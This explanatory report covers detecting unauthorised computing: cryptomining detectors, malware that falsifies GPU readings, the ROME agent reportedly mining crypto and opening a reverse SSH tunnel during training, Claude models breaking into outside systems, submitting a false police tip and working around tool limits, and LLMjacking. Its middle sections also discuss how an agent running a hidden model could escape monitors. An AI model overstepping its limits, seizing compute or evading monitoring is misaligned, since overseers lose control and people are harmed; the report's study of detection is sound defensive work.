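Security researchers have questioned the use of processor counters for security for years. Tekiner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of its pitfalls by Das and colleagues. Lachtar and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Zhou and colleagues to support the claim that rewritten code can defeat malware detectors based on standard counters.

One problem is noise. The same program can produce different counts on two runs, because other programs and the operating system interrupt it at different moments. Gangwal and colleagues restarted the laptop before each recording and left out each program's start-up phase, which a provider cannot do with a customer's machine. When a processor switches between programs, a detector may also attribute one program's events to another. Counts of last-level cache misses can include activity from other cores, because all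 the cores on a chip usually share that cache.

Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues point out that cloud tenants may be unable to read processor counters because these belong to the provider. Tenants can record system calls, but *Real-Time Multi-Modal Subcomponent-Level Measurements for Trustworthy System Monitoring and Malware Detection* (2025) warns that an intruder may be able to corrupt readings that software takes on the compromised machine.

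CryptoGuard assumes that the miner does not try to gain extra privileges, and Lachtar and colleagues don't monitor programs with administrator rights. These choices make some sense for malware on a server already in use, but they fail against a thief who orders new machines through a hijacked account, because that thief is the administrator of every machine from the start and has no reason to install a detector.

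The most serious weakness is the choice of test data. Gangwal and colleagues split their recordings at random, so nearly every innocent program in the test had dozens of recordings in the training set. Park and colleagues divided each five-minute recording by time, training the first stage on the first 168 seconds and testing it on the last 90. Both tests mainly measure whether a detector can recognise programs it was trained on. Gangwal and colleagues also tested mining programs absent from the training data, but neither team reported a test on new innocent programs, which a public cloud would run in great numbers.

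A detector with a perfect score on a small test can also raise many false alarms in use. Gangwal and colleagues had 550 recordings without mining per laptop. Even if all 550 were independent and the detector got every one right, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, on a cloud where one machine in a thousand is mining, about five in six alarms would be false.

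A false positive rate applies to each check, not to each machine. If CryptoGuard checked a machine every hour and its errors were random, a rate of 2.4% would produce a false first-stage alarm about every 42 hours. The second stage would dismiss many of these false alarms, but it examines every process on the machine and could misclassify any of them.

Mining is still easier to detect than malware in general, because a miner has to run a publicly known algorithm for a long time, while a program that steals passwords can work in many different ways and finish in seconds. The doubts about counters are therefore a better reason to distrust the exact scores than to give up on the method. A large trial on the ordinary workloads of a real cloud would resolve much of this doubt.

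### Detectors that combine evidence

Some researchers avoid the problem of unrepresentative training data by using no labelled examples. Gomes, Dias and Correia, in *CryingJackpot*, group the machines on a network by similarity and treat any machine left alone in its group as suspicious. Their 2020 system combines 61 readings from the Windows operating system, such as processor time and memory use, with 37 measurements of network traffic. It flags a machine when at least two of its three grouping methods mark that machine as suspicious.

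Combining network data with the operating system's readings produced an F1 score of 97%. This was 39% higher than with network data alone and 4.5% higher than with the operating system's readings alone, so those readings contributed most of the accuracy. The system also worked when most machines on the network had heavy loads, a condition in which a simple load threshold would fail.

The test network was largely artificial. Gomes and colleagues recorded nine uninfected machines and copied them with random variations until they had 300 to 400 for each day of the test, so these machines were more alike than real ones would be. Each day's test also had only one victim. The authors acknowledge that several victims may end up in the same group, where none stands out. A thief who starts a hundred identical miners in a hijacked account would create that situation.

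*CloudShield* learns to predict the processor counters of normal cloud workloads, including AI training, and treats unusual prediction errors as anomalies. It then pauses the main workload and compares what is still running with known attacks and known harmless programs. This second check cuts false alarms by up to 99%. Averaged over the tests, the system had a false positive rate of 0.34% and missed 0.06% of attacks, while four standard methods all had false positive rates of at least 1.4% and missed at least 6.9% of attacks. The tests used attacks that steal data or corrupt memory, so they show that counters can support anomaly detection on busy servers, but not that the system would find miners. Few customers would also accept a provider pausing their work to investigate.

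Another option is to rank the alarms. In an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Sysdig engineers describe a classifier that reads containers' system calls in near real time. They consider a yes-or-no answer insufficient because malicious activity is much rarer than ordinary activity. A probability lets staff investigate the likeliest cases first, although it adds no evidence about the doubtful ones.

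### Mining slowly

A thief can also throttle the mining, keeping the same algorithm but running it less, which reduces the thief's income in direct proportion. Gangwal and colleagues admitted that throttled mining might evade their detector, but they did not measure this. They assumed that a thief would not want to give up the income.

A miner can easily evade a threshold on its instruction count by throttling itself. Lachtar and colleagues' alarm, which triggers at 2.5 billion instructions a minute, misses a Monero miner running below about 44% of full speed. But throttling doesn't change the mix of instructions the miner executes while running. When the team trained classifiers on a broader set of instructions, the best one detected every miner in the test, even at 5% of full speed, with a false positive rate under 2%. Another classifier matched that detection rate but flagged 40% of harmless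 programs. The data set had just 272 samples, so the difference in their false positive rates is more informative than the perfect detection rate.

Park and colleagues ran miners at four levels of processor use and compared the F1 scores of three detectors:

| Evidence that the detector uses | 12.5% of processor | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls (CryptoGuard) | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
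| System calls (older detector) | 90.9% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Processor load | 33.3% | 33.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

A detector that gives every program the same label would score 33.3% on an evenly divided test, if the score is an average over miners and innocent programs. The load-based detector therefore probably stopped distinguishing the two when the miners' processor use fell to somewhere between 50% and 25%. The system-call detectors' scores hardly changed. But the slowest miner in this test used 12.5% of the processor, and the browser miners that Tekiner and colleagues found often used only about 10%.

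These results also depend on examining each process separately. A provider that reads counters from beneath a virtual machine is in a more trustworthy position, but it may get only the total for everything inside, where other programs' instructions dilute the miner's. In Lachtar and colleagues' counts, XORs make up about 34% of the instructions in SHA-3 hashing and 1.5% in an average benchmark. If hashing accounts for a tenth of a machine's instructions, the overall share is about 4.7%, close to the 4.3% in one innocent benchmark, a program that draws 3D scenes.

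Lachtar and colleagues argue that very slow mining is not worth a thief's trouble. By their estimate, a miner that earns $32.78 an hour at full speed earns $1.64 at 5% and $0.33 at 1%. The amounts look far too high for a single ordinary computer, since the same paper mentions an estimate of $1.7 million a month from 10 million victims, or 17 cents each. The proportions are sound, but they leave out how long the theft lasts. If a miner earns r a day at full speed, runs at a fraction f of that speed and survives for T days, the total is

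income = r × f × T

Mining at half speed earns more in total if it more than doubles the time before someone notices. According to Park and colleagues, a mining operation called WatchDog went undetected for two years. Mining for two years at 5% of full speed would earn about as much as mining for five weeks at full speed.

A detector that catches only fast miners is still useful because it limits how much computing a thief can steal from each machine. To make up the loss, the thief has to break into more machines, and each break-in is another chance of discovery. A slow miner may not noticeably affect the service on a server that the victim already runs. But if the thief has ordered machines through a hijacked account, throttling the miner doesn't delay a cost alert, because the rent stays the same.

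## Mining on graphics processors and malware that falsifies their readings

Most of the detectors described so far are designed for ordinary processors. AI models train and run mainly on graphics processors, so mining on those chips is the closest hardware precedent for unauthorised AI. In one documented case, the mining malware also falsified the readings operators rely on.

### How operators watch a graphics processor

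Operators usually check a graphics processor with the command-line tool nvidia-smi or a dashboard that collects readings from many machines. Most such tools get their readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The utilisation figure is the share of a short recent interval, at most about a second, during which the card was running any computation. It shows whether the card is busy, but not how much of its capacity is in use or what it is computing.

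A sensor on the card measures its temperature. The card's driver software collects the value, NVML requests it from the driver, and the monitoring tool displays it or sends it to a dashboard. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine can change the value at any of these software steps.

An attacker can also cut off the readings. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, October 2026) described a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that passes readings on to dashboards. The flaw let outsiders crash the monitoring without logging in, and hundreds of exposed servers were vulnerable. An operator can notice a gap in the readings but has no reason to notice false values within the normal range.

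### AI servers as targets

Thieves now search for AI servers specifically. *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes a campaign found in March 2026 by Censys, a company that maps devices connected to the internet. ComfyUI is an interface for AI image generators. People often run it on rented machines with powerful graphics cards and leave it open to the internet without a password. Censys counted more than 1,000 exposed servers after excluding honeypots (decoys meant to attract attackers).

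The attacker had a list of 105,210 addresses at three cloud providers. In one pass over about 6,400 of them, the scanner found 624 ComfyUI servers, confirmed 214 as vulnerable and recorded 97 successful break-ins. The attacker's logs show that the scanner ran into many honeypots, which may account for some of the 97.

The malware mined Monero on the ordinary processor and Conflux on the graphics processor. It gave its processes names like those of routine Linux and NVIDIA components, and where it had administrator rights it hid the processes from standard tools. A later version reserved each graphics card for the miner so that rival thieves couldn't use it. That would presumably also stop the owner from generating images, a failure the owner would find hard to miss.

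The ComfyUI campaign is one of several cryptomining campaigns against AI systems. Markovic (2026), *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, describes PoeLLM, malware that mostly hit AI tools such as LiteLLM, which routes requests to language models, and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, by Gund and Maniath (2026) at Microsoft, also reports mining among the attacks on exposed AI systems. Much the same machines would suit a rogue AI system that needed somewhere to run, and these campaigns show that many of them are easy to break into.

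### SANSAR

Ray is open-source software that divides AI jobs among many machines. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025) describes a campaign in which attackers on Ray clusters kept CPU use to about 60% and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's own monitoring. An operator who checked the graphics processors with a different tool might still have noticed the load.

A year later, another group falsified the readings one software layer lower. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Elastic Security Labs observed the activity in late October 2026. The intruders entered through an exposed part of Ray that accepts jobs. They used nvidia-smi to list the machine's graphics cards and later obtained administrator rights.

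They then installed SANSAR, a program that managed one miner for the ordinary processor and another for the graphics processor. SANSAR received commands over Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom. A rootkit, which is malware that alters the operating system to hide activity, concealed processes, files and network connections.

The intruders also placed their own layer around NVML. Monitoring tools that used it reported 0% utilisation, a random temperature between 36 and 46 °C, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts, so their alarms for high utilisation would never go off. A classifier that depends on NVML readings would receive the same false numbers, so its accuracy in laboratory tests would offer no protection.

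The intruders left other evidence, which Elastic documented. They had submitted commands as Ray jobs, sent the list of graphics cards to an outside server and opened connections to machines they controlled. They had also stored the rootkit on disk so that it could load again after a restart. A rootkit hides connections only from people who look for them on the infected machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network can still record them. An investigator can also examine a copy of the disk on a clean computer.

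The invented readings weren't very plausible either. Many graphics cards draw well under 100 watts when idle, so 0% utilisation at 180 watts should look odd. If the malware picks new random values for each reading, the reported temperature could also jump several degrees in a moment, which the mass of a real card's heat sink would prevent. Operators could check for these inconsistencies, though a more careful forger would avoid them.

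### The magnetic mark of mining

A sensor outside the machine avoids this problem because the intruder's software can't reach it. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects mining on a desktop computer's graphics card with a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 and is attached to the computer's side panel.

The signal comes from the cable that supplies the card with power. A current I in a long wire produces a magnetic field at distance r of

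B = μ₀I / (2πr)

where μ₀ is a constant. During mining the current can reach 30 amperes, and the field close to the card is around 100 microteslas, roughly twice the Earth's. When the current rises and falls, so does the field.

Mining makes the current rise and fall at a steady rate, because the card computes hashes in batches. Each hash needs some of the card's registers, which are small stores for the numbers in use, and the supply of registers limits how many hashes fit in a batch. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti has 28 processing units with 65,535 registers each. If a hash needs 80 registers, a unit has room for 819 hashes. In practice it takes 800, because the card runs them in groups of 32. The whole card therefore handles 28 × 800 = 22,400 hashes at a time. At 33 million hashes a second,

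batches per second = 33,000,000 / 22,400 ≈ 1,473

Xiao and colleagues observed a magnetic peak for each batch, and they measured a clear signal at about 1.5 kHz on this card. Across the 14 models they tested, the predicted frequency differed from the measured one by 4.5% on average.

Other heavy workloads didn't produce this signal. Ethash, a common algorithm for mining on graphics cards, combines hashing with 64 random look-ups in memory, which are meant to stop specialised mining chips from having an advantage. The signal disappeared when the team removed either the hashing or the look-ups, but the currency's rules require both.

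The team recorded 18,998 samples of mining and 57,820 samples of 80 harmless tasks, including AI training, games and physics simulations. Thirty-six of the tasks kept the graphics card more than 99% busy, so a utilisation alarm could not have distinguished them from mining. MagTracer detected 98.6% of the mining samples on average, and 92.1% on the card model where it performed worst. Its false positive rate averaged 0.31% and did not exceed 0.69% on any card model.

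But each sample lasted only about a second. If the detector checked a card every second and its errors were random, a false-positive rate of 0.31% would produce about 268 false alarms per card per day. Because miners run for hours, a host could wait for many positive results in a row. This would remove random errors, but not errors caused by a long-running program that resembles mining.

Disguising the mining program by changing its code made almost no difference to the detection rate, and the rate stayed above 98% for mining software and currencies missing from the training data. But it fell to 70.6% when the card mined with two algorithms at once, and below 50% when a demanding game or graphics program ran alongside the miner and cut the miner's hash rate by more than 79%. Xiao and colleagues consider mining that slow unprofitable, but a thief can make up for the low speed by mining for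 long enough.

Pearl, a new currency, might evade MagTracer entirely. Its miners perform matrix arithmetic, the main operation in AI models, and its protocol doesn't check whether the result serves any real AI system. Nobody appears to have tested MagTracer on Pearl, but there is little reason to expect matrix arithmetic to produce the signal of a memory-heavy hash. In June 2026, *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reported a study's estimate of the network's size and a 38% rise in the cost of renting graphics processors. If some of the extra demand came from paying miners, mining on a rented machine would also be weaker evidence of theft than it used to be.

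### Magnetic sensors in a data centre

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector in a small server room with more than 30 servers, where it caught 97.4% of mining samples and raised no false alarms, showing that it works despite magnetic noise from nearby machines. The main experiments used a computer with a single graphics card, and all 14 models were consumer cards. The team has proposed a data-centre version but hasn't tested one.

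The first requirement is a sensor close enough to every card. The working range was about 24 cm through a metal panel. A standard server rack is about 48 cm wide, so the team suggests one sensor in the middle of each server. A sensor there would pick up the combined field of several cards, so one card's mining might be hard to detect while seven others train an AI model. Many AI servers also mount their graphics processors on a shared board instead of giving each its own power cable, which could change the signal considerably.

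The host would also need training recordings for each model of card. When the team trained the detector on the GTX 1080 Ti and tested it on the other 13 models, the average detection rate fell to 83.3%, and on one model it was 49%. The prototype costs about $40, so a large operator would probably spend more on collecting those recordings and maintaining thousands of sensors than on the parts.

MagTracer is hard to attack partly because it has no network access, but a data centre needs its sensors to send alarms to its operators. If the sensors report through the server they monitor, an intruder on that server can block or falsify the alarms. The sensors therefore need a separate network, which must also be installed and protected.

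Xiao and colleagues give two reasons against using the power meters built into many graphics cards. The meters typically take about 100 readings a second, so they can reveal patterns only up to 50 Hz, far below the 1,473 Hz in the example. The readings also pass through the host machine, where an intruder can alter them. A current probe on the power cable would give a cleaner signal than the magnetic sensor, but the team found that fitting one meant cutting the cable.

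### NVIDIA's hash-rate limiter

A chipmaker can try to recognise mining inside the product itself. In early 2021, people were buying NVIDIA's gaming graphics cards to mine Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That February, NVIDIA announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. The driver, chip and firmware checked one another to stop users from removing the limit.

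The limiter failed within about three weeks of the card going on sale, when NVIDIA accidentally released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit in some set-ups. The company withdrew the driver and in May 2021 began selling revised versions of several cards with the limiter. By August 2021, developers of mining software had recovered about 70% of full speed on these cards. In May 2022, NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed on most of them. The limiter had lasted a little over 14 months, and Ethereum ended mining that September.

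NVIDIA faced a harder task than a cloud provider does. The people trying to defeat the limiter owned the cards, so they could install any software and experiment for months without breaking into anything. They also got immediate feedback, because the mining speed rose whenever an attempt worked. A cloud provider can record a suspicion without slowing the machine or telling the tenant, so a thief has no easy way to learn which attempts to hide the mining succeeded.

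### Comparing readings that travel by different routes

SANSAR changed the cards' temperature readings on their way to the operator. It didn't alter the sensors themselves, which presumably kept working. A cloud provider is exposed to the same kind of tampering when a tenant's virtual machine controls the card directly, because the driver and NVML then run inside that machine, under the control of whoever holds the account.

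A host can compare NVML readings with a measurement that doesn't depend on NVML, such as one from a power meter in the rack. Uko's figures for Pearl work out to 350 watts per card. A server with eight such cards under SANSAR would report at most 1,600 watts for them while they drew about 2,800. The meter can't identify the workload, but a 1,200-watt discrepancy is enough reason to inspect the server.

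This comparison detects false readings, but not the theft itself. An intruder who does not tamper with NVML passes the check, and the true readings may look normal on a cluster where the cards are usually busy.

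## ROME, an AI agent caught mining during its own training

People planned all the thefts described so far, even when malware carried them out. In December 2025, however, a research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that graphics processors in its own training system had mined cryptocurrency. The team concluded that an AI agent had started the mining without being asked.

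The agent, ROME, is a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the results. It is fairly small, with 30 billion parameters according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team described the incident in a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report on training such agents, and revised the report in January 2026. The press didn't cover the incident widely until March, in articles such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

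### How the agent was learning

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model reads a task and writes a command. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the code does, runs the command and returns the output. This continues for many turns until the attempt, called an episode, ends and is scored.

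The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and set separate network rules for each. It also has to keep each episode's commands and outputs, because the training updates depend on them. The owner of a hijacked server rarely has comparable controls or records, and usually has only the scattered traces a human intruder leaves.

### From the firewall alarm to the agent's logs

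Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach systems on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The alerts were severe enough that the team held an urgent meeting.

The researchers first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, suspecting that somebody had misconfigured the rules for outgoing traffic or that an outsider had broken in. This was sensible, since human intruders were behind practically every known case of mining on other people's servers.

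The violations then came back intermittently across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. An intruder who still had access could have caused that too, so the recurrence did not implicate the agent, but it gave the team more events to compare with its own records.

The team matched the firewall's timestamps with readings from its systems and with the records of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The researchers checked the logs of those episodes and found the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

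The matching times would be weak evidence without the logs. If n episodes are running at once, and each spends a fraction p of its time executing code, the chance that at least one is executing code at any given moment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 episodes each execute code 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is doing so at any given moment is 99.4%. Almost any firewall alarm would therefore coincide with some agent running code. The match in timing becomes convincing only if the same episodes keep producing the traffic, or if the alarm identifies the machine and the commands in that machine's episode could have caused the alarm. The researchers say they found such commands, but they don't reproduce any in their account.

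The investigation also found a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard encrypted way to control another computer. Normally the outside computer makes the first connection, which a firewall can refuse. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine connects outward and the outside computer sends traffic back through that connection, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it.

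### What the account leaves open

The team doesn't say which currency the processors mined, how much they earned, how many processors were involved or when the mining began and ended, so outsiders can't work out how long it went undetected. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes an attempt that ended when alarms went off and somebody stopped ROME. The team gives a less reassuring account, in which processors did mine, the violations recurred after the first alarm, and the firewall isn't reported to have blocked them.

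The agent's reasons are also unclear. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". In AI safety, an instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and theorists have long expected capable systems to seek money and computing power for that reason. But the team says the tasks did not require mining, and it quotes no reasoning by the agent, so the phrase may mean only that the mining was a by-product of letting a model run code.

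Reinforcement learning could produce mining as a by-product, without the agent having anything like a plan. Suppose the agent tries many commands, some of them irrelevant to the task, and its score depends only on whether the final code passes its tests. An episode that includes mining and still passes gets the full score, so the training update may reinforce the mining along with the useful steps.

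The miner could also have been hidden in the training material. The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one of them contained malicious software, the agent could have started a miner by installing what the task required. The firewall timestamps would still match the agent's episodes, and the logs would show the agent starting the step that led to the mining. The team says no prompt asked for mining or tunnelling, but a malicious package would not need such a prompt to run a miner.

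This kind of attack is realistic. In June 2026, China's cybersecurity agency CNCERT warned that malicious add-ons for AI agents can trick users into running mining software (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*). The ROME team later planted malicious files and vulnerable software in practice tasks to train the agent to avoid them.

Two details could distinguish these explanations: the payment address that a miner must give its pool, and who controlled the computer at the other end of the reverse tunnel. If the address appeared in known malware, the agent was probably an unwitting carrier. If the logs showed the agent creating the address itself, the case for deliberate mining would be much stronger. The team discloses neither detail.

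The model that did the mining may not have been ROME. The researchers say the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, but they describe it in a section about preparing data for later training. In the same part of the report, they also explain that they collected examples by running several language models on the tasks, and one of those models could have done the mining.

Given these gaps, some readers have doubted the story. A prediction market gave it a 45% chance, according to the blog post *The Side Effect*. Suggested alternatives include an employee mining on the side, an outsider slipping instructions to the agent, and the researchers making the story up. Particle News' *alibaba affiliated ai agent rome caught diverting gpus for secret crypto mining* notes that the account rests on a single report and that reporters found no substantive public response from Alibaba.

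Invention seems the least likely of these explanations. A team that made up the story for attention would be unlikely to put it in a subsection about training data and leave journalists to find it months later. The researchers also had the logs, and they first suspected a human. It is reasonable to accept that an agent's commands led to the mining, but whether the agent was in any sense trying to mine remains an open question.

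### Why an ordinary firewall rule raised the alarm

The training curves, the graphs researchers watch to see whether a model is improving, didn't provide the first sign of the mining. These curves usually show averages, such as the share of tasks the model solves. If 10 episodes in a batch of 10,000 failed because the agent was busy mining, the success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the agent mined and still solved the tasks, the success rate wouldn't change.

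Processor use was not an obvious sign of mining either. Generating episodes often accounts for about 70% of the cost of this kind of training. The load peaks when a new batch starts, then falls as all but a few slow episodes finish, leaving many graphics processors underused. A miner could use that spare capacity, and an engineer who saw a busy processor would have little reason to suspect it.

Like other cloud providers' network alarms, the firewall's rules worked the same way whether a person or an AI was mining. Alibaba Cloud ran the firewall separately from the training software, so the agent could not disable it just by changing files in its sandbox.

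The logs had contained the decisive evidence since the agent first mined, but nobody had a reason to look. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded episodes, and a person reading one per minute would need almost two years without a break to read a million. The firewall's timestamps narrowed the search to a few episodes.

### If the agent had run a language model instead

An agent with access to the same processors could have used them for inference, for example by running a language model on a task of its own. Suppose it did so without contacting the internet or probing other systems.

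| Evidence | Mining | Inference with no suspicious connection |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Alarm for mining-like traffic | No alarm |
| Programs on the machine | A miner, which has no place there | A model server, much like those that training already uses |
| Graphics-processor readings | Load at unexpected times | Much the same |
| Cost | Slower training, higher running costs | The same |
| Agent's logs | Commands that start a miner | Commands that start a model, which may look like part of a task |

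No alarm in the second column points directly to abuse. Generating episodes is inference, so the unauthorised work would be the same kind of computation as most of the authorised work. If the agent took 2% of the processors, training would slow a little, but the engineers could easily attribute that to the usual variation between batches.

Operators would probably have the best chance of discovering unauthorized use by comparing what each processor is running with the job the training system assigned to it. The ROME team's software can report the resources that each sandbox uses. A rule that a sandbox for ordinary coding tasks should never use a graphics processor would catch the agent whether it was mining or running a model. It is unclear from the published account how code from a sandbox reached the graphics processors, and therefore whether such a rule would have covered this case.

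The logs would also become less useful over time. They would include the command that started the second model but not that model's outputs, because the training system records only its own episodes. An investigator would have to notice that single command, which might look like a legitimate step in a machine-learning task.

### How other developers found unauthorised actions in 2026

Without a firewall alarm to direct them, developers can still search the transcripts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this after it found that some of its security tests had accidentally given models access to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The models' instructions had described the environment as a simulation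 with no internet access.

The search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then found a fourth break-in, from January, evidence of which had been in its files for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. A reviewer that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 of those 9.2 million transcripts would have produced about 920 false alarms, far more than the number of real cases. The first stage would probably also miss an agent that ran a model on internal machines and never mentioned an outside address.

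A month later, Anthropic disclosed less serious actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. They had also used link shorteners to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. These actions need little computing power, and most resemble ordinary web traffic, so a mining alarm would be of little use in detecting them.

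One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to submit a false tip during an automated test. The model's instructions banned several kinds of action, such as creating accounts, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

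Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", although the delay was actually 81 days. The label kept the tip from investigators but gave nobody a reason to ask who had sent it.

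Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the developer. In October, outside researchers linked a fleet of agents collecting data from Alibaba's maps to Alibaba's rival Tencent. The clue was the name of a proxy, or relay server, in the agents' web traffic, according to Downing (2026), in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*. Some of the agents had labelled themselves "claude", so anyone who trusted those labels would have identified the wrong company.

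In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Both companies have since tried to detect such behaviour as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold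 over cyber risks*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes stricter containment. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access, so any contact with the internet is suspicious and a monitor doesn't need to recognise mining in particular. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But those 35 seconds start only when a person or automated system gives the order, and if an agent quietly ran a second model inside the training cluster, the delay before anyone noticed would matter far more.

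## Stolen access to hosted language models

Human thieves already run unauthorised inference on a large scale. In May 2024, Sysdig reported the first documented case of LLMjacking, its name for using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. The evidence in these cases comes mostly from bills and account logs, with hardly any from processor measurements.

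### Three routes to a model

Companies can send requests to a provider's hosted large language model through a software interface (API), and the provider charges by the token. Each request includes a key or other credential that identifies the account to charge. A thief who copies the credential can send requests from anywhere without breaking into the machines that run the model.

In Sysdig's first case, thieves exploited a flaw in a web server, took cloud credentials from it and tried to call Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services. Stolen or exposed cloud credentials were also the most common way in for the thieves that Mandiant investigated in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group used a fake sign-up page to persuade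 visitors to paste in data containing an active access token, which gave the group access without a password or a second proof of identity.

Many thieves resell the access through a proxy, a server that accepts requests from paying customers and forwards them under stolen keys. Customers can then use the model without handling a key or revealing their identity to the AI provider. Google calls these services LLM Mixers. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them transfer stations. According to SOCRadar, another security company, some of the access they sell comes from fraudulent or pooled accounts instead of stolen keys.

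Other thieves need no credential, because some organisations run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet without a password. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes automated searches for such servers using Censys and a similar service, Shodan.

### From one case to a resale market

In *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024), Sysdig recorded a tenfold rise in thieves' requests during July. Thieves were also enabling new models in victims' accounts, whereas in the first case they had used models that were already available.

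By early 2026 the resale trade was well organised. Morin describes a marketplace, silver.inc, that sold stolen access through Telegram and Discord and accepted payment by PayPal and cryptocurrency. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Because honeypots are decoys, the session count indicates how hard thieves were searching but does not measure how much inference they stole.

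In October 2026, at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed break-ins. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) found that the intruders had searched for stored credentials, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the companies, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its break-in.

Google published Mandiant's cases a few days later, in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that one resale service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the service can profit only by using stolen keys.

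*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking. A reseller may well earn less than a miner for each dollar charged to the victim. The miner Charles Parks turned a dollar of computing into almost 29 cents of coins, whereas the reseller Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. But a stolen key can run up charges far faster than a hijacked machine can, and the reseller doesn't pay them.

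### What one stolen key left in the logs

Read and McCarthy, of the security company Wiz, tracked two business customers' keys stolen in one of the October breaches. Both keys had previously been used heavily from the breached company's servers, so their normal traffic came from a known place. The table shows one key's activity.

| Time | What the thief did | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | Tested the key on Claude Fable 5.1, then on Opus 5.5 | A failed call and a successful one from a home internet address |
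| Next four days | Checked that the key still worked | 14 to 120 calls a day from a small, unfamiliar program |
| Fourth day | Tried many companies' models, one call each | Calls from dozens of addresses; only Fable refused |
| A few hours later | Looked up the account's limits for Bedrock and for virtual machines | Quota requests from a home address |
| 22 seconds later | Began bulk use | A steep rise in calls from the same address |
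| Within the next half hour | Mapped limits and models in other regions from a second machine | More than 1,000 requests in under a minute |
| Over about 30 hours of bulk use | Kept calling until the key stopped working | About 800,000 calls, 90% of them successful |

AWS records calls to Bedrock in CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account. In Sysdig's examples, an entry includes the time, the sender's IP address, the program that sent the call, the model and any error. It doesn't include the prompt or the answer.

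An alert for calls from unfamiliar addresses would therefore have given the customer about four days' warning. A high-volume alert would not have helped until the bulk calls began, when the thief went from at most 120 calls a day to a rate of 640,000 a day.

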